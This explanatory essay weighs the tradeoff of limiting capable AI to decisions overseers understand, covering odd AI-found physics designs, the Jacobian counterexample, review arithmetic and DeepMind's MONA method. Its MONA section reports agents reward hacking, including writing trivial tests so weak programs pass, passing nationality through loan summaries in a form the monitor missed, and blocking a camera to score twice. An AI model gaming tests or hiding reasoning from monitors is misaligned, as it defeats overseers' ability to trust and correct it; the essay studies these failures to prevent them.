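# The cost of restricting capable AI to decisions humans find intuitive

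## What it means to restrict an AI to decisions people find intuitive

An AI system that outperforms people at a task can still be restricted to decisions that a competent overseer finds sensible. The overseer is the person or group who judges the decisions, with or without the help of tools. Because the overseer rejects decisions whose point they can't see, the restriction blocks some harmful decisions that nobody would have recognised as harmful, as well as some excellent ones. People who disagree about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile often have different restrictions in mind.

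LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, detects ripples in spacetime by sending laser light up and down two four-kilometre arms and comparing their lengths. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had spent years refining the instrument, and his colleagues gave a design program lasers, mirrors and other parts and let it arrange them. Adhikari said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that if a student had handed in the result, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous." The layout had an extra three-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the light detector, and the team needed months to see why it helped. The ring probably exploits a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari estimated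 that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its designers had used the idea from the start.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) reported 50 layouts from the program, Urania, that beat a planned next-generation detector in simulation, even after they had tuned that detector's settings for each type of signal. A smaller design from Mario Krenn's group, which entangles particles that share no past, has been tested in the laboratory. Its method was so unlike the standard one that Krenn thought it "must be wrong", but it worked when a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built it in December 2024.

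Urania also produced strange designs that were bad. When the researchers scored layouts at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program placed narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies under test, which raised the score without improving the detector. Some of the simplified layouts had too much thermal noise, and the team had to optimise them again with longer cavities. An expert judging by appearance would probably have rejected the good designs along with the bad ones.

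### Three different demands

A decision is *intuitive* if a competent overseer finds it sensible on sight, without seeing its results. A physicist who rejects the ring layout at first glance is applying this standard. Another physicist might ask only that the layout be *acceptable after explanation*, meaning that the overseer approves it after hearing the reasons for it. A third might not care about the reasons and ask that the layout be *checkable*, meaning that people can reliably test its correctness even if no one finds it intuitive.

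The ring layout is not intuitive on sight, but it is once explained. By 2025, many of Urania's other tricks were not intuitive in either sense. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, an announcement that year by the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, described them as still "completely alien" to the researchers. The simulator can only partly check the designs. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists suspension thermal noise and alignment control noise among the effects that the program's noise model leaves out.

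The demands are easier to tell apart in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, concerns polynomial functions that move the points of a space around. If a function's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes space around any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial function can always undo such a function. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how two well-known mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each published a claimed proof with a subtle error in it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the language model Claude Fable 5.

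Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in an afternoon at most. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, explains that a tedious but simple calculus exercise shows the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and that the map sends two different points, (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4), to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the argument with a proof checker almost immediately. But experts could not yet explain why the example works. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why it does.

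An overseer who relied on the experts' literature would have done even worse with the next such result. In August 2026 Alpöge announced, again with Claude's help, that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that an influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure could exist, and that there was already a formal proof of a version of Alpöge's result when specialists were only beginning to digest the argument.

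A check is still not a safe substitute for an explanation. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the rest home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Any doctor would find that absurd, but a test against the hospitals' records would have confirmed it. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. That explanation makes it plain that the rule is unusable, since following it would have meant sending home patients whom prompt care was saving. The records covered patients who got the usual treatment, so they could not show what would happen without it, which is what the hospitals needed to know.

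A decision can also look right, pass the available checks and still be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people completing Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes added a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, but they readily saw that something was wrong when the checks failed visibly.

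A solution is *legible* if a human reader can follow it and spot errors. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes legibility from explainability, which is an account of how the model actually reached its answer and can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also splits checkability into two conditions. Completeness requires that an honest solver always produces correct solutions and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a solver of the same kind has written to deceive it. Soundness alone is not enough, because a useless verifier that rejects everything would satisfy it.

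### How training produces decisions nobody expected

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the expected sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Training can therefore strengthen an action that earns nothing now because it leads to reward ten steps later, and someone who sees only the action may see no reason for it.

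*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Urania's narrow resonances are an example of the same failure, although Urania follows gradients through simulated physics instead of using RL. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling choice like AlphaGo's Move 37 can simply be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward is a stand-in for what people want, a baffling strategy may instead score well because the reward is wrong about unfamiliar situations, and that overseers cannot always tell such a strategy from a brilliant one.

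*Outcome supervision* trains or judges a system by its final results, such as whether an answer matches or a patient lives, and leaves the system free to reach them in any way. Kirchner and colleagues trained their solvers this way on school mathematics problems, using the known answers and not grading individual steps.

*Process supervision* trains or judges a system by the steps it takes. It restricts the system to intuitive steps only if the graders judge steps by what seems sensible to them. A proof checker also grades steps, but it only tests whether they follow logical rules.

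### Where the restriction acts

A restriction applied during training shapes what the system learns to do. MONA, for example, rewards each step by how useful an overseer predicts it will be, not by its later results. The *performance cost* of any restriction is the drop in true results compared with the same system without it. This drop is hard to see when the restriction is applied during training, because nobody can inspect a strategy that the system never learned.

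A restriction can also limit which options are chosen during or after a free search. Krenn and colleagues restricted Urania in this way when they capped the mass of a suspended mirror at 200 kilograms, capped the laser power reaching each element, and penalised layouts that would damage their own parts. Those limits concern what engineers can build. A rule that admitted only layouts with some symmetry would have acted at the same point for a different reason, and it would have excluded the early designs, in which Adhikari saw no symmetry or beauty. Researchers also apply filters of this kind to themselves. After an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress.

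The pneumonia project applied the restriction to whole models. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, had 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) On another dataset, the gap was only about 0.02. The investigators chose logistic regression anyway. They knew how to fix the asthma problem in the network, but they were worried because they could not understand the network well enough to find similar problems, such as a rule that pregnancy lowers risk.

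The last form is the human veto, in which the system proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it before anything happens. Rejecting or replacing the recommendation, as clinicians do with decision-support software, is called an *override*. A practical advantage of the veto is that it leaves a list of rejected proposals, so someone can later estimate what was lost by rejecting them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the veto as a game in which a robot proposes an action worth U to a human. The human gets U by allowing the action and 0 by switching the robot off. A human who always knows whether U is positive rejects exactly the bad proposals, so asking them never makes the result worse. The paper then drops the assumption that the human always knows this, using the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool,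 where nobody should give the toddler an off switch.

### What a review is worth

Most overseers fall somewhere between the perfect judge and the toddler, and simple arithmetic shows where a review starts to pay. Take the decision a human would have made as the zero point. Suppose the AI's unusual decisions bring total benefit G and total harm H, and a reviewer rejects a share f of the good ones and a share c of the bad ones, counting each decision by its size. Without review the unusual decisions are worth G − H. With review they are worth (1 − f)G − (1 − c)H. The difference is the value of the review:

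cH − fG

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model gives the same result when the alternative to case-by-case review is letting the robot act freely. When the alternative is rejecting everything unusual, reviewing each case gains (1 − f)G − (1 − c)H. Review is the best policy only if it beats both alternatives.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are unusual. Seventy of these are one unit better than the human choice and 30 are one unit worse, so G = 70 and H = 30. The other 900 match what a person would have done, so they don't affect the total. Silent defects like those in the coding study break that assumption, and restricting the AI to intuitive decisions would not prevent them. Rejecting all 100 unusual decisions loses a net 40 units. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the worse decisions (c = 0.8) and 30% of the better ones (f = 0.3) prevents 24 units of harm and loses 21 units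 of benefit, a net gain of 3. If f rises to 0.35, the review causes a net loss of half a unit.

If one of the 30 bad decisions loses 100 units instead of 1, H becomes 129, and rejecting everything unusual, which was the worst policy, now gains 59.

| Policy | Unusual decisions judged correctly | Value if every harm costs 1 | Value if one harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything (c = 0, f = 0) | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
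| Reject everything unusual (c = 1, f = 1) | 30 of 100 | −40 | +59 |
| Stricter reviewer (c = 0.8, f = 0.3) | 73 of 100 | +3 | +82.2 |
| Lenient reviewer (c = 0.3, f = 0.1) | 72 of 100 | +2 | +31.7 |

The two reviewers are almost equally accurate, and when all the harms are small, they are worth almost the same. When one harm is large, the stricter reviewer is worth more than twice as much as the lenient one, and the lenient one does worse than a blanket ban that is wrong 70 times out of 100. Average accuracy therefore cannot be used to rank these policies. Past records may not reveal the problem either. If a harm of that size occurs independently in about one in 1,000 decisions, a log of 500 decisions has roughly a 61% chance of containing none, and anyone relying on a log with no such harm would conclude that the ban was simply a waste.

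A reviewer can be strict without being skilled, though. One who cannot tell good from bad and rejects half of everything has c = f = 0.5, and loses 20 units in the first version of the example. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well a judge discriminates separately from how readily the judge says no, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same framework to people who monitor AI systems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both in five language models acting as reviewers. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and the researchers varied how detailed an account of the checking came attached. When the evidence did not identify the restaurant it described, a detailed account raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60% of the sound recommendations and cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero, but the models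 hardly changed in how well they told sound recommendations from flawed ones. On 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 300 mistakes instead of 202, so the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The evidence against every planted error was in plain view, so we should not expect human reviewers of unfamiliar strategies to miss so few.

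The 82.2 in the table rests on a similarly generous assumption, that the reviewer catches the large harm as often as the small ones. If only the chance of catching the large harm changes, and the reviewer's record on everything else stays the same, review beats the blanket ban as long as that chance is above about 57%. It could fall below that if, for example, the most damaging proposal came with a convincing explanation. Rejecting everything unusual would then be the better policy, even though it would also reject all 70 good decisions.

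## The case for keeping an AI within what its overseers understand

Judging each case separately is never the best choice for an overseer who can't tell good unusual decisions from bad ones at all. Such an overseer rejects the same share c of each, so the value of the review, cH − fG, becomes c(H − G). If the unusual decisions do more good than harm, this value is negative, and the overseer should let them all through. If they do more harm than good, the value grows with every rejection, and the overseer should reject them all.

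People who want to keep an AI within what its overseers understand expect very capable systems to put overseers in roughly this position, and expect H to be larger than G. Most would also rather intervene during training than rely on a veto, so that the system never learns strategies an overseer would have to reject.

### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an early version of this idea, *approval-directed agents*, in 2014. Such an agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating, whereas a goal-directed agent takes the action it predicts will lead to the best result. Because the overseer gets time to think, the standard is closer to "acceptable after explanation" than to "intuitive".

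Christiano, who calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur, acknowledges that Arthur is limited to ideas that look good to both of them. If Arthur plays chess, he won't make a strong move whose point Hugh would never see. Christiano expected the loss to be small in most situations, because Hugh can rate an action by asking what it will lead to, and because people can replace Hugh with stronger overseers as the agents improve.

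He hoped this would make failures milder. If designers give a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, it pursues that goal with all its ability, and hiding the mistake from them helps it succeed. But if Hugh is bored and rates Arthur's actions carelessly, Arthur's work is careless too, and somebody notices.

The ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh would give −100 to driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and any detour with a positive rating beats it. Christiano also saw that Hugh might overrate some actions because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent searching for the highest rating could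 find those actions.

He later illustrated the drawback of this approach with an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up many of the things the AI could have done.

### Trusting a result because of how it was reached

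In their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun turned the idea into a general position on how to build machine-learning systems. They published the essay under the name of Ought, the research organisation where they were developing Elicit, an AI research assistant. They credit most of the ideas to Christiano and the researcher Jonathan Uesato.

People often trust work before they have seen how it turns out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists estimate the age of the oldest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals record the state of the Earth's magnetic field, though nobody will ever be able to check their estimate against the true date. An AI system built on the same principle would split a long task into steps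 that make sense on their own, and people would demonstrate or grade each step.

One argument for process supervision is about usefulness. Developers can't train a system on the thirty-year consequences of a policy without waiting thirty years for the results. Results come quickly for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, so outcome supervision will tend to produce systems that are good at those tasks and poor at long-range forecasting or policy. Process supervision doesn't need results, so it could help with long-range questions as well.

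The other argument is about safety. No practical measure of success fully separates what is good from what only seems good. Once a system is capable enough, the easiest way to get a high score may be to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution, and training on the score will push it towards doing so. If people understand what each component does and why it should work well, they may be able to avoid this.

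Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought illustrate the difference between outcome and process supervision with an AI that advises a business. Under outcome supervision, the AI would learn to make the trades, product launches and hires that looked good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it would imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor aided by AI tools. They also describe a compromise, in which the system shortlists actions that look about equally good in advance and then chooses among them by a predicted long-term measure.

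Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training the whole system for results will almost always do better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced earlier ones with a human-designed structure because they worked much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that process-based systems could resist this pressure. If someone proposed a change that raised the overall score but blurred the roles of the components, another part of the system would reject it. A reader of Ought's essay asked why the people maintaining a system would install such a rule, since they too are under pressure to improve the score. Another reader answered that maintainers also worry about how a system will behave in conditions it never met in training. That worry gives them a reason to want understandable parts, but competitors who are less worried could still build systems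 without them.

### A discovery or a fault in the reward

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind narrowed the argument to reinforcement learning (RL) and proposed a training method based on it. They compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. RL agents do not stay inside it, as AlphaGo showed with Move 37. In Go this is harmless, because the rules determine exactly who has won. Where the reward only approximates what people want, a high-scoring strategy outside the spotlight may be a discovery, or it may be a bad strategy that the reward scores too highly.

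A high score doesn't help an overseer tell discoveries from faults. Suppose that among the strategies a system could learn, discoveries are twice as common as faults, and that both nearly always score near the top. A high score then rules out the ordinary strategies, but discoveries are still twice as common as faults among those that remain. If a fault does more than twice as much harm as a discovery does good, the overseer should reject all the high-scoring strategies. Farquhar and colleagues add that any mismatch between the reward and the designers' intentions matters more as training gets better at finding high rewards.

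The usual remedy is to patch the reward whenever someone notices bad behaviour. This works only if the overseer can see that something went wrong, the designers can fix it without breaking the agent, and they can switch the agent off and replace it, all before serious damage occurs. Farquhar and colleagues thought these were safe assumptions for the systems of the time, but not for much more capable ones.

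Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to make money by using a computer, which discovers that it can email ransomware. Even overseers who never imagined this would probably have a basic scanner for outgoing code that would catch it. But if the designers penalise the agent in ordinary RL whenever the scanner raises an alarm, training can favour disguised versions of the attack that still earn money without being detected. They compare this to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that models kept reward hacking when the researchers simply penalised whatever a monitor flagged during training.

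Another remedy is scalable oversight, which expands what overseers can understand, for instance by giving them AI assistants that help with evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues support it but doubt that it will ever cover every strategy that reinforcement learning can find. So they propose keeping the agent within whatever overseers can understand. The overseer then only has to judge single steps reasonably well, and doesn't have to recognise a bad plan.

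### How MONA works

The method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. From the ordinary RL objective, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, it keeps only r₀, the reward for the present step, and adds an approval term A₀, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training then favours the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A₀

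Short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. A language model that learns to predict one word at a time still writes coherent paragraphs, because the people who wrote its training text planned what they wrote. Similarly, a MONA agent can carry out a long plan if the overseer sees where each step is leading and approves of it. Training no longer rewards plans that succeed for reasons the overseer didn't foresee.

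Farquhar and colleagues target what they call *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. They use a causal diagram to make the effect on incentives precise. Arrows run from an action to the state it affects, from that state to later states, and from each state to a reward. The agent has a *control incentive* on anything that lies on a path from its action to a reward that counts towards that action.

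In ordinary RL, all later rewards count, so paths run from an action through every future state to rewards that count. Training can therefore favour an action because it disables a sensor that will matter ten steps later. In MONA, only r₀ and A₀ count. The action still affects the future, but no path through a future state leads to a reward that counts, so the control incentives on future states and rewards disappear. The incentive on A₀ remains, so training can still favour an action because it makes the overseer wrongly expect good results.

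A proof in the paper's appendix shows that this does not limit the agent to the overseer's level. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward an expert would be expected to collect by taking over afterwards. At each step the agent can choose the expert's action, or a better one if there is one, so its expected total is at least as high as the expert's. In chess, the agent would consider every legal move and choose the one that leaves a given master best placed to finish the game. It can end up playing better than the master, even though it judges moves only by the master's prospects. The overseer has to recognise a good step but doesn't have to think of it, so Christiano's limit is looser than it first sounds. However, the theorem applies to measured reward, so if the reward is faulty, a higher total need not be an improvement.

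Designers can also choose a setting between MONA and ordinary RL, in which training counts the agent's actual rewards for the next few steps and uses approval for everything beyond that horizon. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable but also allows more hacks that fit inside it. This pattern does not always hold. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. An agent can also carry out the first half of a hack because that step looked good for another reason.

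### Where the approval comes from

The overseer has to base the approval term, A₀, on a forecast of what an action will lead to, because basing it on what actually happened would bring the future rewards back in. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce A₀, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Very restrictive, since the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan |
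| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer can misjudge, but approves only what they can see a reason for |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
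| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary RL, except for hacks the simulator can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the final reward | Identical to ordinary RL |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than inventing and executing it. They allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it, so MONA can enforce either that a step look right on sight or that it look right after explanation. But explanations also make it easier to win approval for a bad step, which is a single-step hack.

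An overseer who relies on the prediction market can easily lose this protection. Traders make money by predicting the reward correctly, so if they notice that an agent has found a way to cheat, they will correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer will then pass that prediction on to the agent as approval, without knowing what the approval is for.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments built to make a multi-step hack possible and easy to observe. In the two that used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, the ordinary RL agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards for each step. The only difference was that ordinary RL also credited the first step with the reward from the last.

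In the coding task, the agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. This setup represents a future where people rely on an AI to help define success. The agent was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

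After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested its program only on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs returned a constant.

The ordinary agent scored higher on the measured reward, but the MONA agent scored higher on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen. A simplified example, which ignores a small penalty for long programs, shows how this can happen. The test-writing grade had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests are both correct and earn the full 0.1, and the agent's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary RL, thorough tests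 earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests earn 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training strengthens the habit of writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier. In the programming step, it can earn more only by passing more of the tests it has already written. If those tests cover the problem reasonably well, it has to write better programs. Its measured score is still lower because its tests are harder.

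By the same arithmetic, MONA did not reward thorough tests either. The grader did not account for coverage, so the MONA agent wrote decent tests mainly because the model already did. If the model had started out writing trivial tests, this approval signal would have done little to change that.

The loan task dealt with hidden reasoning. The agent summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. The researchers generated the data so that cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent earned +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality in the summary.

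The ordinary agent did much better than 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. The agent had learned to pass the information through the summary in a form the monitor didn't recognise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.

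A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned extra reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training began, so it never tried doing so. If they are right, leaving visible reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to prevent hidden reasoning.

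The researchers also tested outcome-based approval on the same task. A frozen copy of the model read the MONA agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to favour the right nationality, so both the copy's decisions and the reward again depended on nationality. This is the case in the fourth row of the table, with a model as the overseer.

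The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends as soon as a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both in and earn 2 points. Each move subtracts only 0.01 points, so this hack scores higher than the intended behavior even if it takes ten extra moves.

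A fully short-sighted agent with good approval put one box in the hole and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, agents blocked the camera more often. When the approval was noisy, short-sighted agents often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon restored performance without bringing back the hack, even with considerable noise. The harder it was to block the camera, the longer the horizon could safely be. Nobody will know how many steps the easiest hack takes in a real system, so designers would have to guess low. In another run, an agent that always blocked the camera stopped doing so after training with MONA, which suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from finding the hack.

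A test of MONA with two agents bidding against each other in auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents tried this without ever settling on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

These results are good evidence that cutting off future rewards removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, and that grading each step is not enough if final results still flow back. They are not evidence about how much true quality the cut sacrifices, because in all three environments the only thing to find outside the spotlight was a fault in the reward. None contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer would have failed to appreciate, so G was zero by construction and MONA could hardly have lost on true quality.

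### Approval from an imperfect overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which real overseers will not have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing that approval with approval that a program learned from examples.

Heath, an independent researcher, first examined the data the DeepMind team had released. In that data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. These figures confirm what the team reported, but they come from the original runs and so are not a replication.

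For the learned version, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases and failed the task in the rest.

The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% should not be attributed to imperfect approval, because Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. The short training also means that the absence of hacks is weak evidence. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no chance to hack, and that with longer training it might learn the task, learn to block the camera, or both. The set-up also gives the overseer help that MONA is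 supposed to do without, since someone must label examples of hacks to train the classifier that predicts them. That is easy on a grid of sixteen squares but may be impossible for the strategies that originally worried Farquhar and colleagues.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does nothing against a hack that fits into a single step. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear gets their approval immediately, so cutting future rewards won't stop it. In the coding task, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. The designers' defence is to make the steps small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system, or how much they would slow it down.

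Removing an incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may pick up goals elsewhere in its training and pursue them over many steps, even without a reward for doing so. This is one of several objections to short-sighted training in general.

A MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They think that whether it is worth giving up such strategies depends on how beneficial or harmful novel strategies are, and how likely training is to find each kind.

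MONA's designers did not recommend using it to train the systems of early 2025. The damage those systems could do was limited and people could probably still detect and patch their hacks, so the designers advised developers to improve monitoring first. They wanted the method ready for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. Even before then, they would consider using it where developers care greatly about one safety property, cannot accept even rare disguised failures, and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

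## The case for judging an AI by its results

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine should treat an opaque AI system much as it treats a drug, by testing whether it works. His examples were aspirin, which doctors gave for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which they have prescribed to stabilise mood for more than half a century though why it helps is still uncertain. If doctors had prescribed only drugs they could explain, they would have had to withhold both.

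### Convincing explanations that were wrong

London thinks it is fair to expect experts to give reasons where people understand the causes well. A structural engineer can explain a bridge because engineers know nearly everything that determines whether it will stand. Doctors know far less about the body, so a medical explanation can be convincing and false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

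An overseer who required only that a decision be acceptable once explained could easily have approved both treatments. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there. Some may fail for reasons unrelated to the theory behind them, but a good explanation of why a treatment should work still seems to be weak evidence that it does.

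Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment using associations they couldn't fully spell out, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. If a hospital turns down a more accurate system in favour of a simpler one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. London calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" unless something concrete makes up for that harm. (The argument only applies where the simpler model really is less accurate, which is not always the case.)

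London also interprets the pneumonia project differently from the people who ran it. He thinks the asthma rule correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. With good data on how doctors had treated each patient, even a simple program would have learned that asthma is dangerous outside intensive care. He adds that a readable model can make this mistake more tempting, because people who understand a rule may assume it describes a cause.

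His own standard is much stricter than a good score on old records. Regulators would approve a system for one decision, as they approve a drug for one condition. Developers would test it on data from several places, then compare it with usual care in a prospective trial that measured patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

Even a good trial can miss a rare harm. To be 95% confident that a given kind of failure happens less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 independent decisions without one. To be as confident that it happens less than once in a million, they need about three million. A system that reads medical images can build up a long record quickly, but governments decide whether to go to war too rarely for a system that advises them to ever do so.

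### A regulator who cannot read the model

Testing is harder when the people who build a system want something different from the people who oversee it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models this as a game between a *principal*, such as a financial regulator, and an *agent*, such as a lender. The regulator sets the rules. The lender then studies its data and builds a formula that predicts whether an applicant will repay. The formula may combine hundreds of variables, but the regulator can take in only a summary, such as how strongly the scores depend on a few of those variables.

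The regulator could require a formula simple enough to read in full. The lender then can't hide anything, but the formula predicts less well. Or the regulator could allow any formula and audit the summary.

One of the paper's examples shows what the choice depends on. An insurer pays for invasive heart tests, and some doctors have reasons to order too many of them. Suppose their model overstates the risk of a heart attack by Δ on average. Blattner and colleagues measure losses as squared errors, so if the insurer leaves the doctors alone, it loses Δ². The insurer could instead fix the average prediction before anyone has seen the data. The doctors could no longer inflate it, but they also couldn't correct it if the insurer had guessed wrong. If the true average varies around the insurer's guess with a standard deviation of σ, the expected loss is σ². The restriction is therefore worthwhile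 only if

Δ² > σ²

If σ is 5 percentage points and the doctors inflate the risk by 3, the loss is 9 with freedom and 25 with the restriction. If they inflate it by 8, the loss with freedom rises to 64, so the restriction is better. Similarly, the paper's general result is that requiring full transparency is inefficient when the bias from misaligned preferences is small relative to uncertainty about the world.

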